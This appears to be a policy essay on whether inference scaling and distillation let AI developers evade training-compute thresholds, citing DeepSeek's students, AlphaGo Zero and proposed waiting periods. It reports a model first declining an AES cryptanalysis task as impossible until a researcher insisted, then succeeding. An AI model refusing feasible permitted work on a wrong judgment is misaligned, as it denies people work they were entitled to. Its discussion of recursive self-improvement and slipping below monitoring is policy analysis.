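A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can do more computation on a hard problem only by producing more tokens. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them split a problem into parts, notice mistakes and change their approach. Ruiloba Portilla reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) that an ordinary model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on three tests of science and mathematics. Part of this gain comes from post-training, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length.

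A user can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts are independent, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts, and a better than 99.9 percent chance within 10,000. But the user has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which is easy when the answer is a program that automatic tests can check and hard when it is the design of a laboratory experiment. Real attempts also aren't independent. A model that lacks a necessary idea will fail in much the same way every time.

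Search is a more orderly way of using many attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program for the board game Go, calls its neural network thousands of times before each move to look ahead through possible continuations. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that the trained network had a rating of 3,055 on its own, about the level of a strong professional, and 5,185 with search. On the usual rating scale, a gap that large means the weaker player wins about one game in 200,000. However, Go has exact rules, so the program can predict the consequences of a move perfectly, and few tasks outside games allow that.

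Developers also run several copies of a model as a team of agents. The agents can use software tools, exchange messages, pursue different ideas at the same time and check one another's work. *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, notes that a single task for such agents can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with long reasoning.

### Ord's argument about small models with large budgets

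Ord argues that inference-time scaling could undermine rules based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The first figure is exactly the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and the second is a thousand times higher.

Using 10,000 times as much inference on every question would be too expensive. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, and 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. Ord expects people to spend that much at first on a small number of important tasks. A developer who needs a hundred times as much inference to reach some ability can serve only 1 percent as many tasks with the same chips, so the ability would spread slowly and affect the economy less at first. These limits offer little protection against a user who wants only a few answers,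 and Ord mentions someone seeking the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

He acknowledges that current techniques often plateau after a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that getting past the plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Companies have been doing that work. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because these are different models, the comparison shows how far the range of compute use had widened, but not how much a single model improves across that range.

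Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models with more training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that had the most of both. This is a good defence of using a threshold to select models for scrutiny. It is a weaker defence of a prohibition, because a permitted model that reaches a dangerous level is a problem even if a forbidden model would have been stronger.

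High cost also gives only temporary protection. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the price of a given level of ability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score, at a third of the cost even though each token was more expensive. At a tenfold yearly decline, a task that costs $100,000 today would cost $100 in three years. A training limit would slow the decline, because some of the savings come from newer models, but developers could still train better small models below the limit.

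### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla examined Ord's argument during a fellowship at MIRI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with test results and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. His main analysis used four tests: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

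For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this separately for models with different amounts of training compute, and for models released in different half-years.

In every release period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher at a given number of tokens, and the number at which scores peaked generally grew over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what a model can do, and that thresholds based on it remain useful.

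Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much extra inference makes up for less training. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude of training saved. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25.

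Even the factor of 14 overstates the extra compute needed, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that, for short texts, the compute per token is proportional to the size of the model. If developers divide training compute between model size and training text in the standard efficient way, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Its 14 tokens then take as much compute as 4.5 tokens from the larger model. Actual models vary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20B but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that ratio, the 14 tokens take as much compute as about 10 from the larger model.

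Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI had worked out similar exchange rates in 2023. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute while increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. One of their examples was AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs and selects among them. The table lists their estimates beside those of Ord and Ruiloba Portilla.

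| Estimate | Inference multiplied by | Equivalent to training compute multiplied by | Orders of inference per order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, example of the 10^24 model | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.33 |
| Ord, general estimate | 10 | 3 to 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode | 32 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, easily checked tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 | 10 | 1.4 |
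| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 | 10 | 1.16 |

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore agree fairly closely on how much extra inference makes up for less training. At 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, a 10^24 model would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match a 10^27 model, which is fewer than Ord assumed. They disagree mainly about whether the gains continue that far.

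### Where the gains stop

Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus are weaker evidence on this point than they first appear. Each curve joins the results of different models, so it doesn't show what happens when a single model gets more compute. The models that use the most compute may simply be wordy. Scores also have to level off on a test where the best models already answer nearly every question correctly, whatever those models could do on harder problems.

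He acknowledges other limits. The data become very thin when divided by training compute, inference tokens and release date at once, so he couldn't tell whether the plateaus are becoming less severe for models of a given training compute. The thin data also make it hard to know how much of the advantage of large training runs comes from newer methods. The training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. The tests mostly cover science and mathematics, and the analysis considers only single runs through a test, not selection among repeated attempts.

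That last omission matters most for a training limit. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that when a computer can check answers easily and failures do no harm, a user can usefully run a million times as much inference and need only a thousandth of the training compute. This is the size of the jump in Ord's example. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible cases. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can test each attempt in private, so extra inference may keep improving hacking long after it has stopped helping with other tasks. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to test ideas in a laboratory, where every failure takes time and money.

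Villalobos and Atkinson thought that, for most tasks, even combining techniques would save only two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* similarly says that training and inference compute can be traded for each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

A comparison between the two gpt-oss models suggests that harder tasks favour larger training runs. OpenAI released them on the same day, and they fall on either side of MIRI's ceiling, at about 5 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of customer service tasks. The larger model generally had the advantage on the harder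 tests. Two models from one company can't establish that this pattern is general, but if it is, extra inference is least able to make up for a smaller training run on the most difficult tasks, which presumably include many of the dangerous ones.

Caparelli Piochi thinks the present rules are already out of date. The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that compute thresholds would have missed and that matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models reason at length before answering, so the comparison is better evidence of DeepSeek's efficient training than of inference replacing training. The poster also reports that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times their size at standard settings. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the smaller model would have used a little over one order of magnitude less training compute,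 which is well within the span Ruiloba Portilla accepts.

Regulators could account for extra inference by setting the training ceiling lower. Suppose they judge that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous at ordinary inference budgets, and that users can usefully increase those budgets a hundredfold. At Ord's exchange rate, that increase is equivalent to about 32 times as much training compute, so the ceiling would have to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If regulators are worried about tasks whose answers a computer can check, where extra inference can be equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute, the ceiling would have to be 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's ceiling lies between the two. Exempting inference therefore means stopping more training runs, which somewhat weakens the second premise.

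### Claude's attack on a signature scheme

The most detailed public example of a large inference budget comes from cryptography. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Its designers had submitted it to an American competition for methods that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's strongest models, found a much better attack on it.

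Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published research. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography supervised them, mostly advising on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. One agent investigated the central idea and rejected it too early, but a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

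The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

In a related project, the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. At first it declined to try, on the grounds that no improvement was possible. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas and repeatedly insisted on a difficult target, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The search took about a billion output tokens. Anthropic then needed two researchers for nearly a month to become confident in the result, whereas it could confirm the attack on HAWK by running it.

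These results show that a model already in use, given a large budget, can find weaknesses that experts have missed, at a price many criminal groups could pay. It is hard to tell from them how much the large budget contributed, because Anthropic doesn't report what the model would have found for $1,000.

These results are even weaker evidence about a model trained under a ceiling. Mythos Preview is a frontier model, almost certainly trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic adds that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. This suggests that the improvement came from new training, and supports the first premise, that the danger arises when someone trains a more capable model. But *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack on HAWK required no fundamentally new mathematics and extended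 well-known tools. A weaker model might manage that kind of work with enough attempts.

Researchers could test this by giving a model trained below 10^24 FLOP the same software, the same kind of supervision and $100,000, and seeing how far it gets. They could use CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic and three universities have published for testing models.

The attack on HAWK is more directly relevant to grandfathering. If MIRI's draft took effect now, people could keep using Mythos Preview with budgets at least this large.

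Limiting the number of chips would hardly prevent such use. Caparelli Piochi warns that the total inference compute of agents can far exceed what their model used in training. This may be true of everything a popular model does for all its users, but a single difficult task can take much less. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a billion output tokens take

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

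or about 1/45,000 of the compute for training that model on 15 trillion tokens. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for training, the 16 H100 chips that their draft leaves uninspected could do this much computation in about two and a half hours. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, and the model also has to read what it has written, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take about a day.

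### Models that do AI research

Extra inference can also help people train more capable models under the same training limit. If a company uses its models to find better training methods, a run within the limit produces a stronger model than before. A narrow training limit allows this use because the company is only running models on its own chips.

AI companies already rely on their models for part of this work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to a summary by Fudan University, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's internal projects as of May 2026. The summary also cautions that lines of code are not the same as productivity. Writing code is only part of research, so research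 progress may not grow as much as code output.

The amount of such work that companies can do is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

AI agents could greatly weaken a training ceiling even if people remain in charge of the research. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If AI agents doubled that pace of progress, it would fall to a ninth each year, and the ceiling would lose as much of its effect in two years as it otherwise would in four.

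The ceiling would hold some of this back, because human and AI researchers could test their ideas only in small runs. But that matters less to a developer who plans to train below the ceiling anyway and wants methods that work there.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far this has gone. Ord warns that companies could make their best models substantially more intelligent through inference during training, with nobody outside knowing, because the EU's duties apply only once a company puts a model on the European market. He would require companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them. (Training a model on such improved outputs is a form of distillation.)

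### Testing models at high budgets

Ord thinks regulators should judge a model by what it can do with a large inference budget. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Ord also considers a double threshold, which would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and models above about 10^24 FLOP that are trained to use heavy inference. He concedes that this would make a simple rule less clear.

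Caparelli Piochi's more specific version would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, developers would also keep full records of the model's reasoning, which auditors could request. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges in the poster that a written chain of reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

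A budget for a single call is a poor measure of what a team of agents can do, because the agents can make hundreds of calls. Tests would have to give the model the total budget and the software that a determined user would have. They would also have to allow more computation as inference gets cheaper. A test that uses $100,000 of computing today would better represent what many people can afford in three years than a test that uses $100.

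Such tests are expensive, but they cost far less than training. Fifty tasks with budgets like HAWK's would cost $5 million, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Smaller developers would find the expense harder to bear.

Testing restricts nothing until a model fails. Regulators would then have to stop its release or limit how much inference compute companies offer to customers they haven't vetted. The second measure would not affect ordinary use, but it works only when the developer runs the model on its own servers, since people who download the weights can use as much compute as they like. Under a training limit, the tests would be most useful for choosing the ceiling. If models just below it become dangerous with a thousand times the usual inference compute, the ceiling is too high.

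### A ceiling on running speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would limit inference directly. He proposes that no output of an AI model should draw on more than 10^27 FLOP, counting both training and inference, and that no system should run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. He estimates that about 1,000 H100 chips doing inference reach the reporting speed, so about 100,000 would reach the speed limit.

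Chips could help enforce this. Aguirre suggests building in a meter that requires a new licence after a certain amount of computation, or a list of the other chips each chip may connect to. The list would prevent anyone from joining too many chips into one system.

The ceiling is far above anything an ordinary user does. At 10^20 FLOP per second, a 70-billion-parameter model would produce a billion tokens, as many as Claude used for the AES attack, in about 1.4 seconds. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and he accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible. His speed limit restricts running an enormous, closely connected system, such as millions of agents working on one problem. A company that serves millions of separate customers would presumably not count as running one system, but the rule would have to be explicit about this.

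For the same reason, Aguirre's ceilings don't solve the problem Ord raises. Even with 10,000 times the usual inference, a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes only 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a billionth of his cap on total computation. His speed limit would slow a long computation but not prevent it. A limit low enough to stop one person from spending $100,000 on one task would restrict many businesses and require inspectors to monitor small groups of chips.

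### A waiting period before models help build their successors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. According to details quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a company that has trained a frontier model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

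Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The proposal would not affect customers, since a company could sell the new model during the wait. It would affect only frontier companies, and only one part of their work. They could continue their research with the previous model.

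This last freedom also limits the benefit. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though he stresses that his figures are highly uncertain. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

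Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic should not make longer waits depend on its competitors. He calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would add up to only 84 days if the company is six generations of Claude away from losing control and all progress stops during each wait. Lifland is more favourable, calling even the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and valuing the practice it gives companies, but he would prefer longer waits and a cap on the compute companies use for AI research.

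Amodei, who opposes a general pause, designed the waiting period for a world in which companies keep training stronger models. The waiting period would do little under a training limit. If the limit worked, no significantly stronger models would appear, and the waiting period for the last model trained before the limit would end within three months. Companies could then use their best existing models to improve training methods for as long as the limit lasted.

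A training limit therefore needs a lasting restriction on using models for this kind of research. MIRI's draft includes one within much broader controls on research. A narrower rule could forbid AI companies from using their models to make training more efficient or new models more capable, but let them use the same models for safety research and ordinary products, so hospitals and offices would be unaffected.

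Inspectors could not enforce such a rule by watching chips alone. They would have to see what the company asks its models to do. Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside frontier companies with roughly the same access as employees, which could let them examine the agents' instructions and records. They would still face disputed cases, since a tool that makes training more reliable may also make it cheaper. They would also miss a researcher elsewhere who uses an open-weight model on a few chips to look for better training methods.

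## Distillation: copying a large model's abilities into a small one

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Every use of a large model produces text that a smaller model can be trained on. A ceiling on training compute applies to the student's training, which can take very little compute even if the teacher's took a hundred times the permitted amount.

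### Two ways to copy a model

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 9 percent and Melbourne 1 percent. One form of distillation trains the student to match all of these probabilities, which are more informative than the right answer alone because they also show which wrong answers are more plausible.

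Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. A confident teacher gives most wrong answers probabilities so small that they barely affect training, so the method first evens out the list with a number T, called the temperature:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's raw score for option i. At the normal temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 90, 9 and 1 percent become about 70, 22 and 7. The student then learns by minimising a loss, a measure of its error, with two parts:

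L = w × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − w) × (−log s_c)

In the first part, p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature. This part is smallest when the two lists are identical. In the second part, s_c is the probability that the student gives the correct answer c at a temperature of 1. The weight w sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the correct answers much less weight than the teacher's list. The factor T² compensates for the raised temperature, which weakens the training signal from the first part.

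They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

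This form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which anyone who holds the weights can compute. An outside customer usually sees only text. The other form trains the student on the teacher's written answers, as if they were any other text:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the teacher's token at position t, and q is the probability the student gave that token, given everything before it. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) criticises much of this work for neglecting the full range of answers the teacher could have given, since each written answer is only one of them. Developers can partly make up for this by collecting a great many answers.

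### DeepSeek's six students

The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller student models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected about 800,000 examples, mostly written by an intermediate version of R1. About 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions and other everyday tasks.

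DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on these examples. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in competition mathematics (AIME 2024), difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
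| Llama student | 70 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not published | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The student with 32 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as its teacher R1, reached roughly 90 percent of R1's score on each test. The gap was wider in programming contests, where the student's rating was 1,691 and R1's was 2,029. By the usual rating formula, the student would beat R1 about one time in eight.

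DeepSeek also tried to get the same ability without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 512 attempts at problems. This version solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled one, which shows that a model this small can do better. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning took about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly five times as much as distillation.

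### What a student costs

The student's training compute follows from the rule of thumb. Assume that an example averages 5,000 tokens and that the student sees each one twice. A 32-billion-parameter student then needs

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 = 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The true figure is a little higher. DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens and the students were trained on them two or three times, which gives between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Training even the 70-billion-parameter student took at most about 5.4 × 10^21.

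All of these runs fall below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. The 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves uninspected could do the 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP in about 27 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 itself took about 2,600 times as much compute. Producing the examples took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at rental prices, according to DeepSeek.

These figures leave out the pre-training of the base models, which other companies had already paid for. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a new 32-billion-parameter base model on only about 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as Apertus was trained on. But nobody would need a new base model while existing open-weight models stay exempt.

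### Where students fall short

Test scores like DeepSeek's probably overstate the students' general ability. Three quarters of DeepSeek's training examples were about mathematics or programming, and so were most of its tests. *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that distilled models struggle more than their teachers with unfamiliar kinds of problem. On the other hand, DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its students after distillation, and expected that doing so would have improved them substantially.

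Students also seem to learn reasoning more easily than facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied distillation late in pre-training, using students of about a billion parameters. Standard methods improved the students' reasoning but made them worse at recalling facts than ordinary training did. A modified method improved both, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A student's size may set a firmer limit. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it gets, because common tasks use up its capacity.

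If this holds for larger students, distillation should spread hacking skill, which depends heavily on method, more readily than the specialised knowledge needed to make a pathogen. The difference may be smaller for students that can search a library, because they need to memorise less.

A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because its solution may be correct but useless to a small model that can't follow the intermediate steps. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by showing a student part of a correct solution and letting the student finish it. Students also learn less from a fixed collection of answers than from a teacher that responds to their own attempts during training. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) narrows that gap but doesn't close it, and reports that high-quality reasoning is still found mainly in large or proprietary models.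 A company that owns the teacher can give its students live feedback whenever it wants, so they will tend to be better than an outsider's copies.

### Spreading an ability and raising the highest one

None of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on any of the tests. Distillation transferred most of R1's ability to models that far more people could run, rather than creating a new ability. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing further "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

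A limit meant to restrict who has a dangerous ability fails once people can distil the model that has it. Distillation is less of a threat to a limit meant to prevent any model from gaining the ability, because nobody can distil a model that was never trained. The third premise of the case for a narrow limit, that nothing exempt can reach the same danger by itself, therefore still holds despite distillation if no dangerous model exists when the limit begins.

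Even if inspectors watched every data centre that ran an exempt model, a customer could use the model's answers to train a smaller one that fits in 64 gigabytes of memory and runs far from any inspected data centre. The exemptions for existing models, use and small-scale fine-tuning might each be tolerable alone, but together they would let someone copy the strongest exempt model's abilities. Governments that exempt a company's unreleased models would have to protect those models' outputs as well as their weights.

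Military researchers have already used this kind of copying. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that they had trained Chinese defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

### How a model could climb by copying itself

Distillation could also raise the highest ability if a model's best outputs were good enough to train a better successor, whose outputs could train a better one still. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means getting better results from a model by giving it more inference compute. Ord explains the loop with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose search made its network far stronger:

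1. The process starts with M0, a network with random weights. Given a position on the board, it estimates which moves are good and who will win.
2. Two copies of M0 play 25,000 games against each other. Both use search before each move, so they play much better than M0 alone.
3. Further training teaches the network to predict, without any search, the moves that the search chose and the eventual winners. The result is M1, which plays better than M0 at the same cost.
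4. The same search guided by M1 plays better than it did with M0, and its games become the training data for M2.

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, so it went through about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days.

In Ord's version for language models, M0 would be an ordinary model such as GPT-4o. Amplification would let M0 reason at length, and distillation would train M1 to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning. M1 could then reason at length from a better starting point. Each round might take much less time than pre-training a new model.

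### Why the loop may stall

AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, but the rules of Go determined who won each game, so every round gave the network reliable information from outside itself. Developers can get similar information where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere, a student trained on unchecked answers would also learn its teacher's mistakes. Ord thinks the process might work only in some fields.

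DeepSeek tried the kind of search AlphaGo used and reported it among its failures. A language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, so DeepSeek limited the search, but the model could then get stuck on poor solutions. The search also needs a second network to judge partly finished answers, and DeepSeek found that network hard to train well. It concluded that repeatedly improving a model through self-search "remains a significant challenge".

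Ord lists other possible obstacles. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might take too long, or each successor might have to be larger than the last. A need for larger successors would make a training limit more effective, since a ceiling on compute also restricts how large a well-trained model can be. In October 2025 Ord wrote that there was no sign yet of any company using the method successfully on language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

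Developers nevertheless use parts of the loop. DeepSeek completed one round of it while training R1, when it had an intermediate version write many solutions, kept the correct ones and trained the base model on them. The model solved 30.4 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench before this step and 33.2 percent after it, while its score on medium problems hardly changed. In another small example, Cursor gives a model a hint and then trains it to behave the same way without the hint. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used o1's outputs to train o3.

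The teacher may not need to be strong. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters made a student slightly worse at predicting text like its training data but improved its accuracy on other tasks by 0.7 percent. This small gain came from a single round, and it doesn't show that further rounds would add to it.

### The falling cost of good examples

Amplified answers are expensive. Anthropic's Claude used about $100,000 of inference to attack the HAWK signature scheme, and 10,000 records of work on that scale would cost $1 billion. The loop therefore depends partly on how quickly inference gets cheaper.

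Ruiloba Portilla estimated how fast the cost of a given level of ability falls, using the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests of general ability. For each of several scores, he found the cheapest model that had reached it by a given date. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median of about 73-fold a year. At that rate, examples that cost $1 billion would cost about $14 million a year later.

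The 73-fold estimate is very unstable. When Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the scores with the tidiest trends, the rate rose to 32,000-fold, mainly because OpenAI's first reasoning model was so expensive that everything after it looked cheap. Without that score, the weighted rate was 27-fold. Epoch AI's published rates also vary. One analysis put the rate at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, while another, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, found rates between 9- and 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The cost is clearly falling fast, but the 73-fold figure is too uncertain to base a treaty on.

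Ruiloba Portilla also found that developers are making models smaller for a given amount of training compute. The ratio of a model's size to the size that would use the compute most efficiently falls by 42% each year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps developers who want to generate training data. He concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, though public data can't show whether any company has completed it.

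If the loop worked, it would cast the most doubt on the second premise, that dangerous training needs enormous compute, because each round could be a small training run. If regulators added the rounds together, a developer could run about 65 rounds of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP each before reaching MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. If they judged each round separately, none would be large enough to monitor.

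Even a cumulative count would miss earlier rounds of training if a developer trained each successor from a fresh copy of an old base model, because those rounds would affect the successor only through its training data.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Regulators could close this gap by adding some of the teacher's compute to the student's. Adding only the compute that produced the examples would achieve little. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 4 billion tokens takes

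2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

or about a fifth of what the student's own training takes. Discarded attempts would raise the figure, but hardly enough to matter.

Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total would be far stricter. Every student of R1 would start at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, above MIRI's ceiling. A shop's chatbot would also exceed the ceiling if the shop had fine-tuned it on a few hundred answers from a leading model. So would new base models, because the public web now contains a lot of AI-written text. To exempt these cases, the rule would need a minimum amount of teacher text, perhaps 100 million tokens from any one model, a fortieth of what DeepSeek used. The minimum would have to be lower for data about hacking or biology, because some dangerous skills might take less text to teach.

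Enforcing such a rule requires identifying the teacher model from which a student model was distilled. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) presents a test that tries to infer this from the student. In a controlled experiment, the test identified all the students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason at length. Overall, it was right in 83 percent of cases when only the student was unfamiliar, and in 60 percent when the teacher was unfamiliar too. Among models distilled from R1, it was right in 26 of 28 cases.

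A regulator would be closer to the first situation, because it would know which exempt models to look for. The test might be good enough to decide whose training records to inspect, but not to prove a violation. The test could also do little about a student model that someone trained in secret and never released.

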